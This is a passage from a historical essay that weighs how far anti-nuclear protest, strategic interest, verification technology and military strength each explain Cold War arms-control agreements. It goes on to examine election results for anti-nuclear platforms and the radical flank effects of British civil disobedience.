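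Gorbachev said publicly that his new thinking had absorbed ideas from scientists, doctors and anti-war groups. But he wanted their support, so he had a reason to say this. At the Moscow forum in February 1987 he appealed directly to what he called "the giant social movement" against nuclear weapons. In private he could be much less sympathetic. After Reykjavik he told the Politburo about the summit's effect on peace movements abroad, but he also said that "one must not let pacifist sentiments penetrate the armed forces".

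Gorbachev, like Brezhnev, wanted to win over Western public opinion, but he was willing to concede more to do it. Brezhnev wanted the marchers' help but kept Sakharov in exile. Gorbachev began to reconsider the treatment of political prisoners partly, according to Zubok, to win over Western scientists and anti-nuclear liberals. He also let American seismologists into Kazakhstan.

Presenting itself as a supporter of disarmament made it harder for Moscow to defend its other habits. For years Soviet negotiators had denied having more troops than NATO in central Europe. *Anatoly Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session, 8 May 1987* records the argument that "letting the lies stand" would cause even more trouble with public opinion, since Moscow was calling for disarmament while avoiding it at home. A leader who only wanted to manage public opinion could have kept lying, as earlier Soviet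 leaders had.

Gorbachev would very probably have wanted a treaty on the Euromissiles even without the Western movements, and his need to settle with Reagan would have pushed him towards a separate one. Without the movements, he seems less likely to have stopped nuclear testing for eighteen months with no American response, or to have invited a private American group to verify the halt. Their influence on him is clearest in this moratorium, but it produced no treaty while he was in power.

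## Can strategic interest and technology explain the agreements without protest?

The superpowers signed several agreements in years when few people were marching against nuclear weapons. Historians who give protest little credit offer three main explanations: the limits suited both governments, new technology made them possible, or American strength forced Moscow to accept them. The first explanation is the strongest rival to Wittner's thesis. But in the dispute over missile defences, protest helped change what the American government thought it could get and keep.

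### Parity, allies and the spread of the bomb

The standard strategic explanation is that both superpowers wanted stability, meaning that neither could gain by striking first. The American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the idea in 1961. A country whose missiles can survive a surprise attack does not have to fire first in a crisis, and its enemy has less reason to attack. A good treaty would therefore limit weapons that could destroy the other side's missiles, and defences that could stop the missiles that survive.

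SALT I did only half of this. It froze the number of missile launchers, but let each side put several warheads on one missile and aim them at different targets. One missile could then destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, so each side had more to gain from striking first. Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks".

Cameron concludes that the search for stability cannot by itself explain Cold War arms control, because the superpowers were also protecting their joint dominance. The Partial Test Ban Treaty grew out of concern about Germany's future, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 dealt with the spread of the bomb to other countries. After China's first test in 1964, a US government committee warned that if countries such as India followed, West Germany might too. Moscow shared this fear. In 1966 it accepted a West German seat on NATO's nuclear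 planning committee, while Washington quietly dropped a plan for a NATO missile fleet with multinational crews. Realism explains the 1968 treaty very well, since it had no mass movement behind it and mostly limited other countries' weapons.

Realism also explains much of SALT I. The Soviet Union was catching up in missile numbers, and Nixon worried that allies would stop believing the United States would risk its own cities for them. A treaty could cap the Soviet build-up while the Americans kept their lead in technology. Nixon went on developing the B-1 bomber, the MX missile and a new submarine missile, partly because the Pentagon would not otherwise have supported the agreements. Kennedy had made a similar bargain over underground tests in 1963, and President Obama paired New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, with a plan to modernise the American arsenal. Hawks and nervous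 allies evidently had more bargaining power at this stage than protesters did.

But Cameron's explanation is not purely realist. He also describes unrest inside both blocs, and says the American revolt against the Vietnam War and the military policies behind it had the most direct effect on Nixon's approach to arms control.

### What each side could check, and what it could spare

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, cited in War on the Rocks, argue that arms control is so rare because inspections that can detect cheating may also reveal military weaknesses. Satellites offered a way around this problem because governments could use them to count missile silos without anyone's permission. SALT I did not limit warheads, partly because satellites could not show how many were inside a missile and partly because the United States led in missiles with multiple warheads.

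Governments could also use verification as an excuse. In the START talks, the United States refused to limit cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines, arguing that nobody could tell the nuclear ones from the conventional ones. Privately, American officials thought the weapon "too valuable to trade away", according to *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron 2025), which draws on declassified records. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually each promised to deploy no more than 880 nuclear missiles of this type, with no means of checking.

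Some of the weapons governments gave up were also easy to spare. Wallis, in *How Boycott and Divestment Campaigns Helped Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, calls the ground-launched version of the cruise missile the least militarily significant of the three, and the INF Treaty did not cover the air- and sea-launched versions. When the Senate considered START I, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces could still hit about the same range of targets.

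Technology is much less useful for explaining when governments signed. The same satellites were overhead in 1983, when talks collapsed, and in 1987, when they succeeded. The INF Treaty also needed inspectors on the ground, and the change by 1987 was that Gorbachev was willing to let them in.

### The fight over missile defences

The dispute over anti-ballistic missiles is the best test of these explanations because we can compare what officials said in private about Soviet interests, technical doubts and public opposition.

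President Johnson approved the first American ABM system, Sentinel, in 1967. Hawks in Congress and the Joint Chiefs had been pressing for one, and Johnson feared that Republicans would accuse him at the next election of leaving an "ABM gap". Sentinel's official purpose was to stop the few missiles China might build. Its interceptors carried nuclear warheads, and Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, notes that ten of the fifteen planned locations were major urban centres. Critics called the sites "megaton magnets" that would draw Soviet warheads towards the cities, and worried that an interceptor might explode by accident.

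Few senators objected at first. In June 1968 an attempt to delete Sentinel's construction money failed 72 to 12, according to Voteview's *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 470*. Then the Army began announcing sites. A speaker in a House hearing transcript on govinfo describes "significant protest" in Chicago, Detroit, Seattle and Los Angeles.

Lang (2015), in *SMDC History*, describes a public meeting that Army engineers held in Reading, Massachusetts, on 29 January 1969 about how construction would affect the town. An official review of letters to Congress that month had found no organised opposition there, but some 1,800 people came despite heavy snow, many of them from elsewhere. They asked about accidental explosions and shouted at the presenters. Afterwards, former advisers to President Kennedy urged his brother, Senator Edward Kennedy, to join the opposition, and he wrote to the secretary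 of defense. On 6 February the Pentagon halted work on every site.

Nixon ordered the government's review of Sentinel on 20 January, before the meeting in Reading, so the meeting cannot have caused the review. But Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, said that the halt in construction was meant "to pull the teeth of public criticism". Kissinger wanted to keep the programme and had little sympathy for its critics, so his statement is fairly good evidence that opposition caused the halt.

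In March, Nixon revived the system as Safeguard and moved the first sites to missile fields in Montana and North Dakota. Time's *Shelving the Safeguard* recalled marchers shouting "No bombs in the backyard!" and ranked the dispute second only to Vietnam in the passions it stirred. Moving the sites did not end the opposition, which suggests that people cared about more than their own backyards. The Historic American Engineering Record's *Safeguard* quotes a 1969 article reporting that opposition continued in Fargo, North Dakota. Opponents in the Senate were also gaining ground, and an aide warned Nixon on 10 March that even the new plan would probably lose by 58 votes to 42.

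Nixon lobbied hard for Safeguard, which narrowly survived in the Senate on 6 August 1969. Vice-President Spiro Agnew broke a 50–50 tie in its favour on one amendment. Another amendment, which would have allowed research but barred deployment, failed by 51 votes to 49, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 55*.

Local protest was one of several reasons that opposition in the Senate had grown so much in fourteen months. Democrats were now voting against a Republican president's programme, and the Vietnam War had made military spending less popular. Scientists, including every former presidential science adviser, also testified against Safeguard. But scientists had been making similar arguments for years. *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000) documents a White House panel's 1965 recommendation against deployment, but Johnson went ahead two years later. The protests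 probably gave the scientists a more attentive audience.

The government's own experts had serious doubts about Safeguard too. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the White House that the system's contribution to its military missions would be "very slight". The Army estimated in one analysis that the first two sites would save only 20 American missiles in an all-out attack on them. By January 1971, Kissinger was complaining that the government was "justifying a missile defense which won't work".

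The Soviet Union also wanted limits. Its scientists had decided by 1967 that a nationwide defence was not feasible, and its negotiators said in November 1969 that they wanted to curb the technology. In April 1970 the Americans offered to let each side defend only its capital. Kissinger apparently expected the Soviets to refuse, but they promptly accepted. This was awkward, because Congress would not pay for a site in Washington. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed two sites each, and a protocol in 1974 reduced this to one. The only American site became fully operational in the autumn of 1975, and within days the House of Representatives voted to shut it down.

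Moscow's interests and Safeguard's flaws explain why a treaty was possible, but not why Nixon agreed to give up most of the system. He knew about the flaws in March 1969 and went ahead anyway. Nixon later said he had always wanted Safeguard as a bargaining chip. Spinardi found no definitive evidence either way in the archives, but thinks Nixon also wanted a real defence against China. Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American delegation, argued that the 1969 debate made Nixon more willing to trade by showing him that political support would not last.

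Garthoff's account makes it plausible that protest played a role, mostly through the Senate. But the protesters may have helped the treaty partly because they failed to stop Safeguard in 1969. If one more senator had voted against it, Nixon might have had much less to trade for limits on Soviet missiles.

### Peace through strength

In 1992 the elder George Bush said, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," a remark Wittner quotes in Boston Review. Bush credited "peace through strength" instead. The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War* summarises and criticises this argument. On this account, American military spending threatened to bankrupt Moscow, Soviet technology could not meet the challenge of SDI, the Euromissiles countered the SS-20s, and Soviet leaders then chose Gorbachev to seek terms.

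Wittner counts the historian John Lewis Gaddis among those who take a similar view. But in *John Lewis Gaddis on Reagan and Gorbachev*, Gaddis gives a lot of weight to Reagan himself. He argues that if Reagan had died when he was shot in March 1981, Bush would have become president and probably would not have challenged the Cold War status quo. Bush would have had the same economy and weapons laboratories, so on this view American power was not enough without Reagan.

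START I is the best evidence that strength mattered. *Negotiating Primacy* compares what each side wanted in 1985 with the terms of the 1991 treaty.

| Issue | Washington wanted | Moscow wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defences | No new limits | New limits as a condition of the treaty | No new limits |
| Heavy land-based missiles | Special cuts | No special cuts | Moscow cut its heavy missiles from 308 to 154 |
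| Air-launched cruise missiles | Permission | A ban on those with a range above 600 km | Permission, with generous counting rules |
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limits | A ban on those with a range above 600 km | High limits outside the treaty, with no checks |
| Mobile land-based missiles | A ban | Permission | Permission, with restrictions |

The counting rules favored the United States. The treaty nominally limited each side to 6,000 warheads, but it counted many American bombers as carrying 10 cruise missiles when they could carry 20. American officials thought the United States could deploy as many as 9,500 warheads, against about 7,000 for the Soviets. Gorbachev complained that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". He needed to cut military spending, and by the summer of 1991 he was also hoping for Western financial aid.

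Protest does not explain the terms of START I well. The freeze campaign wanted to stop new weapons on both sides, and the Soviet opening position in 1982 was also a freeze on long-range forces. The treaty instead let the United States deploy its new submarine missile and stealth bomber.

But the terms are better evidence of Soviet weakness than of the success of Reagan's build-up. The Soviet economy had many problems of its own. Gorbachev also thought small nuclear advantages were meaningless. In May 1987 he told the Politburo that if they started counting every rifle, they could "forget about building socialism". A leader who believed this might have made similar concessions to a less heavily armed America.

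Wittner first answers the argument from strength by pointing out that Gorbachev, his adviser Chernyaev and Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving ambassador in Washington, all denied that American military might had intimidated them. These denials are weak evidence, because Soviet officials had as much reason to deny giving in to Reagan as American officials had to deny giving in to protesters. Supporters of the argument from strength sometimes cite Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, a former Soviet foreign minister, who spoke about American pressure at a conference in Princeton in 1993. Wittner says that his full remarks were more nuanced.

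Moscow's actions on SDI are more informative. In September 1989 it stopped insisting on new limits to missile defences as a condition of START, although it received no firm assurances in return. Economic desperation may partly explain this, but leaders who were terrified of SDI would probably have fought longer to restrict it.

Wittner's second reply is that domestic resistance to the MX missile made Washington want a deal. Shultz and Carlucci broadly agreed, and Edwin Meese told Wittner that the cuts to the missile had left the country with "some vulnerability". But *Negotiating Primacy* shows that Nixon, Ford and Carter had all tried to limit the Soviet Union's large missiles, so this aim was older than the fight over the MX. It also calls the changes Reagan made to his START position in return for MX money "mostly cosmetic". If that is right, the MX fight probably made a treaty more urgent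 for the Americans without much changing what they wanted from it.

The bargain over the MX may have unexpectedly helped Moscow win a concession on mobile missiles. Reagan also had to support Midgetman, a small missile on a mobile launcher, while his negotiators were asking Moscow to ban mobile missiles. Paul Nitze warned him that the contradiction would make both policies look unserious. In 1988 Shultz said that Washington might allow mobile missiles, which was the only major point that Moscow won. Soviet stubbornness was probably the main reason, but pressure from Congress had made the American position harder to defend.

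Bush was also wrong to say that the administration hadn't listened. In April 1982 Secretary of State Haig told Reagan that they needed a dramatic proposal "to reverse the momentum of the peace movement". Officials then began to describe their new weapons and treaty proposals as good for stability, a word that critics of the build-up had been using against them. *Negotiating Primacy* treats this as a change of language that protected the existing policy and helped defuse the movement, which makes it a good example of co-optation.

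### Protest and agreements from 1963 to 2010

| Date | Agreement | Mass protest against nuclear weapons | Main strategic reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Past its peak | Settling Germany's status after the Cuban crisis |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Low | Keeping the bomb from other countries |
| 1972 | ABM Treaty and SALT I | Low, after local protest in 1969 | Near-equal forces; avoiding a race in defences |
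| 1979 | SALT II | Low, but about to grow | Near-equal forces; American worry about large Soviet missiles |
| 1981–84 | None | Highest | Each side was building new weapons |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | Well below the 1983 peak | Gorbachev's need for better relations |
| 1991 | START I | Low | Soviet economic crisis; American wish to cut heavy missiles |
| 1993 | START II, which never took effect | Very low | Russian weakness; the same American aim |
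| 2002 | Moscow Treaty | Very low | Both sides had more warheads than they needed |
| 2010 | New START | Very low | Replacing START I, which had expired |

SALT II took seven years and three American presidents to negotiate, and no mass movement demanded it. Governments can therefore agree on limits without protest. The Senate never ratified the treaty, and a movement like the freeze would have found it very difficult to save it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments still mostly kept to its limits until 1986, which suggests that the limits suited them.

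New START is even harder for Wittner to explain. Like START I, it put no new limits on missile defences, counted bombers generously and let both sides modernise their weapons. Protesters from the 1980s may have helped to make such treaties a normal part of relations between Washington and Moscow, but it is hard to imagine what evidence would show it.

Wittner's point that arms control suffered setbacks after the movements shrank is stronger. But the setbacks may instead have come from the treaty sceptics in the Senate, whom *Brakeman or booster?* blames, or from Russia being much weaker than the Soviet Union had been.

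Protest was at its height from 1981 to 1984, and the American build-up was well under way, but neither produced an agreement during those years. Anyone who credits either one with the later agreements therefore has to argue that its effect came later, under Gorbachev. Wallis says that American nuclear policy did not change at all in this period, which ignores the changes in Reagan's negotiating offers. He credits later boycotts of weapons companies with helping to bring about the INF Treaty, but admits that there is no direct evidence that they affected the industry.

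### Why the dates cannot settle the argument

ASCF, an American group that favours military strength, points to a strong correlation between Reagan's build-up and Gorbachev's change of policy, while Wittner points to one between protest and arms control. But the build-up helped to provoke the protests, so the two happened at the same time, and we can't tell from the dates which of them mattered.

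There are also too few cases. Suppose an agreement depends on mass protest, a shared strategic interest and a way to check compliance. Each can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations, and the table contains perhaps three. Most of the agreements had a shared interest and some way to check compliance, but little protest. The early 1980s had protest and satellites that could check compliance, but not much shared interest. The test ban arguably had all three. Nobody can tell from this record how often protest produces a treaty when the other two conditions are met, because all three were present together at most once.

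The nine agreements are also not independent of one another. New START replaced START I, which grew out of the SALT talks. It is also easy to conclude afterwards that a treaty served both governments' interests because they signed it. A fair test needs evidence from before the signing, such as the 1967 Soviet finding that nationwide missile defence would not work.

Strategic explanations and those based on protest are often compatible. *Cold War Termination* argues that structural forces did not determine when or how the Cold War would end, and that leaders' choices mattered most. The same is true of individual treaties. A government's interests also depend on what its public will tolerate. Safeguard was worth less to Nixon once he doubted that Congress would keep paying for it. A realist can call his decision to trade it away strategic, even though opposition at home was part of his calculation.

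Wittner's strongest claim, that arms control resulted primarily from a citizens' campaign, does not fit the Non-Proliferation Treaty, SALT II, START I or New START. It would be easier to defend if he limited it to nuclear testing and a few particular weapons.

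## Did anti-nuclear platforms win or lose elections?

Nixon's doubts about Safeguard came from Congress, which answers to voters. In the 1980s several parties campaigned on the movements' demands. Most of these parties ended up in opposition, but few of the elections were decided by the issue of nuclear weapons, so the results are only limited evidence that voters rejected the demands.

| Election | Party and demand | Share at previous election | Share | Outcome |
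|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 1982 | Labour: refuse cruise missiles | 28% | 30% | Largest party, but in opposition |
| West Germany, 1983 | Social Democrats: negotiate harder before deciding on the missiles | 43% | 38% | Lost |
| West Germany, 1983 | Greens: refuse the missiles | 1.5% | 5.6% | Entered parliament |
| Britain, 1983 | Labour: refuse cruise missiles and give up British nuclear weapons | 37% | 28% | Lost heavily |
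| New Zealand, 1984 | Labour: ban nuclear ships | 39% | 43% | Won |
| United States, 1984 | Democrats: mutual freeze | 41% | 41% | Lost 49 states |
| Netherlands, 1986 | Labour: refuse cruise missiles | 30% | 33% | Opposition |
| Britain, 1987 | Labour: much the same as in 1983 | 28% | 31% | Lost |

### Britain in 1983 and 1987

The British Labour Party is the usual example of a party badly hurt in elections by its support for disarmament. In its 1983 manifesto, Labour promised a non-nuclear defence policy within one parliament, whatever other countries did. It then won its lowest share of the vote since 1918.

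Defence hurt Labour. In a Gallup survey for the BBC, 38 percent of voters named it as one of the two most important issues, more than named any other issue except unemployment, and they overwhelmingly preferred the Conservatives on it. Labour also looked divided, since James Callaghan, its most recent prime minister, attacked its defence policy during the campaign. The British Social Attitudes survey that year found that only about a fifth of people wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons while other countries kept theirs. But more people thought American missiles made Britain less safe than thought they made it safer, so Labour might have done better by opposing only the missiles.

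The Falklands War of 1982 makes the effect of the nuclear issue harder to measure. That summer the pollster Robert Worcester and the journalist Simon Jenkins wrote in an American Enterprise Institute magazine (1982) that the war had been a boon to the governing party "for the time being". Political scientists still disagree about how long the boon lasted. David Sanders and colleagues argued in 1987 that it was worth about three points for a few months, and that an improving economy explained most of the Conservative recovery. Others have found a larger effect. The war may also have made voters take defence more seriously, in which case Labour's policy would have lost the party more votes.

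Labour's split matters more. In 1981 several former Labour ministers left to found the Social Democratic Party, which fought the election in alliance with the Liberals. Together the two parties won 25 percent of the vote. The Conservative share fell slightly, but with its opponents divided, the party won a majority of 144 seats. Unilateral disarmament was one reason for Labour's split, along with Europe and Labour's internal rules, so the split and the nuclear issue aren't entirely separate causes of its defeat.

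In 1987 Labour was more united and gained three points with nearly the same policy. About 35 percent of voters named defence as a leading issue, and they again strongly preferred the Conservatives on it. But the political scientist Ivor Crewe concluded that Labour would have won if people had voted only on the main issues, because it led on unemployment, health and education. Many voters, however, thought the Conservatives would make them better off. Defence probably worsened a defeat that Labour would have suffered anyway.

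### Missiles and coalitions in West Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark

West Germany held an election in March 1983, eight months before parliament voted on the missiles. Schmidt had already lost office because the small Free Democratic Party had left his coalition over economic policy and made Helmut Kohl chancellor. The new Social Democratic candidate, Hans-Jochen Vogel, avoided clearly rejecting the missiles and called for more serious talks. The party lost the election and did not reject the missiles outright until that November.

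The two sides hardly changed in size when Kohl won in 1983, so his victory is weak evidence of a mandate for the missiles. The Social Democrats and Greens together won about 44 percent in both 1980 and 1983, while Kohl's Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats went from about 55 percent to about 56. Voters mostly confirmed the Free Democrats' switch from the Social Democrats to Kohl, at a time when more than two million people were out of work. For the peace movement, the main change was that the Greens now had 27 seats. This gave the Social Democrats a competitor on the left and a reason to harden their position, although many of their members already wanted to.

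In the Netherlands, Labour opposed the cruise missiles and gained votes in 1982 and 1986. It became the largest party in 1982, but the Christian Democrats and the right-wing Liberals together won 81 of the 150 seats, enough to govern without it. In 1986, after the government had agreed to take the missiles and about 3.7 million people had signed a petition against them, the same two parties won 81 seats again. The prime minister, Ruud Lubbers, had campaigned on finishing his economic programme. Many Christian Democratic voters disliked the missiles, but evidently too few of them changed parties over the issue to end the coalition's majority.

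Danish opponents of the missiles got a parliamentary majority without winning an election. From 1982 Poul Schlüter led a minority government that relied on the small Radical Liberal Party to pass its economic policy. On security the Radicals voted with the left, and together they passed more than twenty resolutions that Schlüter opposed, which required Danish diplomats to add dissenting footnotes to NATO statements. Schlüter put up with this because he cared more about the economy and wanted to stay in office. The footnotes embarrassed NATO but did not stop the missile deployment, and none of the missiles were going to Denmark. The footnotes ended after the 1988 election, when the Radicals joined the government.

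### New Zealand's winning platform

New Zealand is the clearest case of an anti-nuclear party winning an election and then keeping its promise. In June 1984 Marilyn Waring, a member of the governing National Party, said she would support an opposition bill to ban nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships. The prime minister, Robert Muldoon, had a majority of one and called an early election. Labour won, refused entry to an American warship in 1985, and passed the ban into law in 1987.

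Even here the economy probably decided the result. Muldoon had frozen wages and prices, the country was heavily in debt, and there was a run on its currency during the campaign. A new free-market party also took 12 percent of the vote, much of it from National. But the new party and the smaller Social Credit Party also opposed nuclear ships, so nearly two-thirds of voters chose a party with that policy. The policy at least did not drive voters away.

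New Zealand's demand was unilateral, like British Labour's, but voters had to give up much less. The country had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed enemy nearby. The ban put its alliance with the United States at risk, but most New Zealanders hoped to keep both.

### The American referendums of 1982

American freeze campaigners avoided the British problem by asking both superpowers to stop. Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)* reproduces the question in the first statewide vote, which asked for a "mutual" moratorium and reduction "with appropriate verification". Voters who distrusted Moscow could comfortably support that, and the measure won three-quarters of the vote.

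Jagoda (1982), in *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states*, called the November votes the largest referendum in American history. None of the votes bound the federal government. The figures below come from an article by the political scientist Austin Ranney in the Reagan Library's White House file *Nuclear Freeze (5 of 16)*. They leave out some late and absentee votes. Turnout is the share of the voting-age population.

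| Place | Yes | No | Yes share | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin (September) | 641,514 | 205,018 | 76% | 24% |
| Massachusetts | 1,319,442 | 471,968 | 74% | 41% |
| District of Columbia | 79,219 | 34,366 | 70% | 23% |
| New Jersey | 1,255,468 | 643,780 | 66% | 34% |
| Oregon | 606,143 | 378,780 | 62% | 50% |
| Rhode Island | 161,852 | 112,011 | 59% | 38% |
| North Dakota | 139,089 | 98,882 | 58% | 50% |
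| Montana (against basing the MX there) | 162,164 | 121,536 | 57% | 50% |
| Michigan | 1,585,809 | 1,216,172 | 57% | 43% |
| California | 3,795,732 | 3,439,082 | 52% | 40% |
| Arizona | 273,146 | 397,462 | 41% | 33% |
| Total | 10,019,578 | 7,119,057 | 58% | |

Ranney lists Montana separately because its question was about the MX missile. Counts that say the freeze won in nine states probably include Montana. Cortright puts the yes vote at more than 11 million, presumably by adding votes from cities and counties that held their own referendums.

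The freeze's 58 percent majority was impressive, but well below the 70 percent or more it usually had in polls. Some supporters may have changed their minds after hearing the arguments against it. These states were also not a representative sample of the country, and midterm voters differ from poll respondents.

The turnout figures suggest that many people did not care very much about the freeze. Ranney points out that turnout on the freeze averaged 37.6 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for all the notable referendums that year. That comparison is a little unfair, because Wisconsin voted in September and turnout in the District of Columbia was very low. Comparing questions on the same ballot is fairer, but the freeze still drew fewer votes than some others. About 230,000 more people voted on handgun control in California, about 140,000 more voted on bottle deposits in Massachusetts, and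 more people voted on whether to outlaw blackjack in North Dakota.

The White House could also find comfort in the other results. Wayne Valis, an aide, sent the article to a colleague with a note saying that, by Ranney's count, conservatives had won three-fifths of that year's referendums. Massachusetts voters, for instance, backed the freeze and the death penalty on the same day.

The freeze probably had little to do with the Republican losses in Congress that autumn. Peterson reports that Reagan's approval rating fell from 60 percent in mid-1981 to 35 percent in January 1983, as unemployment rose. He also finds that Republicans lost seven percent of the Catholic vote compared with 1980, and that some politicians feared losing more votes over the freeze. The bishops' support for the freeze may have contributed to this loss, but many Catholics were also industrial workers in a recession.

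### How Mondale lost 49 states with a popular policy

All the main Democratic candidates for president in 1984 endorsed the freeze, so the issue could do little to help voters choose between them. Alan Cranston, the early favourite of freeze activists, did badly in the first contests and dropped out. The nominee, Walter Mondale, expected the issue to bring out Democrats. A campaign memo in Democracy in Action's *1984 Democratic Presidential Primary* lists nuclear arms control alongside education, women's rights and the economy as a reason they would vote. The campaign committee Freeze Voter supplied thousands of volunteers. Mondale lost the general election, winning only Minnesota and the District of Columbia.

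Most voters had other priorities. Market Opinion Research's *U.S. National Post Election Study* (1984) interviewed 3,000 people that November for the Republican congressional campaign committee. When interviewers asked which issues had been important to them, 17 percent named the economy, 14 percent taxes and 11 percent the nuclear arms race. About 42 percent said they were better off than four years earlier, and 18 percent said they were worse off.

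Mondale's own message on arms control also reached few voters. When interviewers asked half the sample what the Democrats had been trying to tell voters, 22 percent mentioned taxes, which Mondale had promised to raise, and 9 percent mentioned nuclear arms control. The Republicans paid for this survey, but for their private use, so they had little reason to want flattering answers.

Support for the freeze was also vague. Peterson cites an April 1982 poll in which 74 percent favoured a mutual freeze, while 56 percent had not yet formed an opinion of Reagan's disarmament policies. Many people supported a freeze because they wanted the arms race to stop, not because they had compared the freeze with Reagan's policies and rejected his.

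In a TIME poll late in the 1984 campaign, voters thought Reagan better able than Mondale to reduce the risk of nuclear war, by 45 percent to 38. If 70 percent of those voters favoured a freeze, then at least 32 percent of all voters polled favoured one without thinking Mondale better able to reduce that risk. Reagan's lead on dealing with the Soviet Union was much larger, at 56 percent to 32. A mutual freeze needed Moscow's agreement, so someone could reasonably want one and still prefer Reagan as the negotiator.

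Reagan made this easier by moving towards the same position. After his conciliatory speech in January, he gave another at the United Nations on 24 September. Four days later he received the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, at the White House. Boston Review describes Reagan as stung by Mondale's charge that he had never met a Soviet leader. Reagan told Gromyko privately that he dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons.

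Other Republicans had also proposed reductions instead of a freeze. In May 1983 Bill Ress, a state senator in Ohio, tried to replace a resolution for a mutual freeze with one for mutual reductions, but his amendment failed by one vote. When both sides say they want fewer weapons, a voter who cares about the issue has less reason to switch parties.

### Was fear of nuclear war really Reagan's weakness?

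Richard Wirthlin, Reagan's pollster, remembered that fear as "a huge vulnerability". He also told Wittner that the campaign considered Mondale "within striking distance" from June to early August 1984.

Memos from that summer confirm that Reagan's campaign was worried about Mondale. The Reagan Library's *Political Affairs January 1984-July 1984 (1)* includes a note on a Gallup poll of 20 July that had Reagan two points behind. The campaign's analysts thought the sample contained too few Republicans and put him five points ahead. In Wirthlin's surveys, Reagan's 13-point lead among women had become a 4-point deficit after the Democratic convention.

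But the memos do not show that nuclear weapons were the reason. Wirthlin attributed the changes to the convention itself, including the nomination of Geraldine Ferraro for vice-president and a speech by former President Carter. Neither of his two memos of 26 July mentions nuclear war. The TIME poll fits his later account better. Reagan led by 7 points on preventing nuclear war but won the election by 18, so this was one of his weaker subjects, but he was popular enough to win despite it.

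### Can a losing platform move the winner?

Cortright argues that the nuclear freeze movement succeeded in 1984 even though its candidate lost, because Reagan won partly by taking over its message. He quotes Randy Kehler, the Freeze Campaign's coordinator, who thought Reagan was "quite different" in 1984 from how he had been in 1980. Cortright is responding to Maar, who thinks the defeat did the campaign "irreparable damage".

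Both can be right, since a campaign can change its opponent's behaviour and be ruined in the process. The Gromyko meeting is fair evidence for Cortright, because it followed so soon after Mondale's attack. It probably won few votes, since two-thirds of presidential voters in the Market Opinion Research survey had made up their minds before September. But Reagan's advisers could not know that he would win so easily, so a threat that only looked serious could still have influenced a cautious campaign.

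The movement's electoral threat to Reagan ended on election day in 1984. He had beaten a supporter of the freeze in 49 states and would never face the voters again, so he could have stopped at the speeches he had made and the meeting he had held. He kept pursuing disarmament in his second term mainly because he wanted it, and also because Congress still controlled the money for his weapons. If he had been less sincere, the election would have left the movement with few commitments to hold him to.

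New Zealand, where the anti-nuclear platform had won, is a better example of one that changed its opponents' position. Labour was re-elected in 1987 with its nuclear ban in force, and the National Party promised to keep the ban before returning to power in 1990. In Britain, by contrast, Labour gave up unilateral disarmament in 1989, after Margaret Thatcher had kept the country's nuclear weapons and won three elections.

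## Did civil disobedience help or harm the wider movement?

CND, the freeze campaign and the parties that took up anti-nuclear demands all had to persuade cautious voters. Some activists instead broke the law by sitting down in streets, cutting fences and hammering on warheads. Moderate leaders often feared that this would discredit the whole movement. There is little evidence that it did, or that it made the moderates more powerful.

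### Radical flank effects

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that radicals do to moderates in the same movement. In *Radical Flank Effects*, he classes groups as radical or moderate by how far outsiders accept their aims, language and tactics as legitimate, so a sit-down protest can be radical in one country and ordinary in another.

| | Positive effect | Negative effect |
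|---|---|---|
| Moderates' funds | Donors give more, to strengthen the alternative to the radicals | Donors stay away from the whole cause |
| Public support | Moderates look reasonable by contrast | Moderates look guilty by association |
| Access to officials | Officials deal with moderates in order to isolate the radicals | Officials refuse to deal with anyone in the movement |

Haines developed the idea by studying the American civil rights movement, and tested it mostly with financial data. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, explains that Haines compared the outside income of seven organisations from 1952 to 1970. The moderate groups' income generally rose from 1957, while that of the two most radical groups generally fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money.

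However, 46 percent of his income figures were estimates or missing, though the gaps were worse for the more radical groups than for the moderates, whose income matters most to the theory. A bigger problem is that donors may have given more because civil rights had become the main issue of the day, whatever the radicals did.

Haines also argued that Congress passed the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 partly because moderate demands looked better than the radical alternative. Morgan lists the Black Panthers among the radicals in this argument, but the party formed in October 1966, too late to have influenced either law. Other militants could still have had this effect.

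### The Committee of 100

British pacifists formed the Direct Action Committee in 1957 to oppose their country's hydrogen bomb tests. One supporter, Harold Steele, planned to sail into the test area near Christmas Island but never got there. In December 1958 members obstructed the building of a missile base in Norfolk, and dozens went to jail. CND's leaders distanced themselves from the committee.

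The same committee had planned the first Aldermaston march that Easter, and the artist Gerald Holtom designed the peace symbol for the march. CND soon adopted both. The radicals thus helped the moderates by giving them their best-known event and their emblem. This benefit did not depend on the moderates looking reasonable by contrast.

In October 1960 Bertrand Russell resigned as CND's president and helped launch the Committee of 100, which organised civil disobedience on a much larger scale. CND's chairman, Canon John Collins, wanted to work through the Labour Party, whose conference had voted for unilateral disarmament that month. He thought mass law-breaking would put this at risk.

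Police arrested 826 people at a sit-down near Parliament in April 1961. Before the next big sit-down, in September, the authorities jailed Russell, who was 89, and other leaders, and banned the gathering. Thousands came to Trafalgar Square anyway, and police made 1,314 arrests. Russell's week in prison made news around the world. In December the committee tried to enter or block several military bases, but far fewer people came than it had hoped, and police arrested about 850. A court then jailed six organisers for up to 18 months under the Official Secrets Act. The committee never again matched its September turnout.

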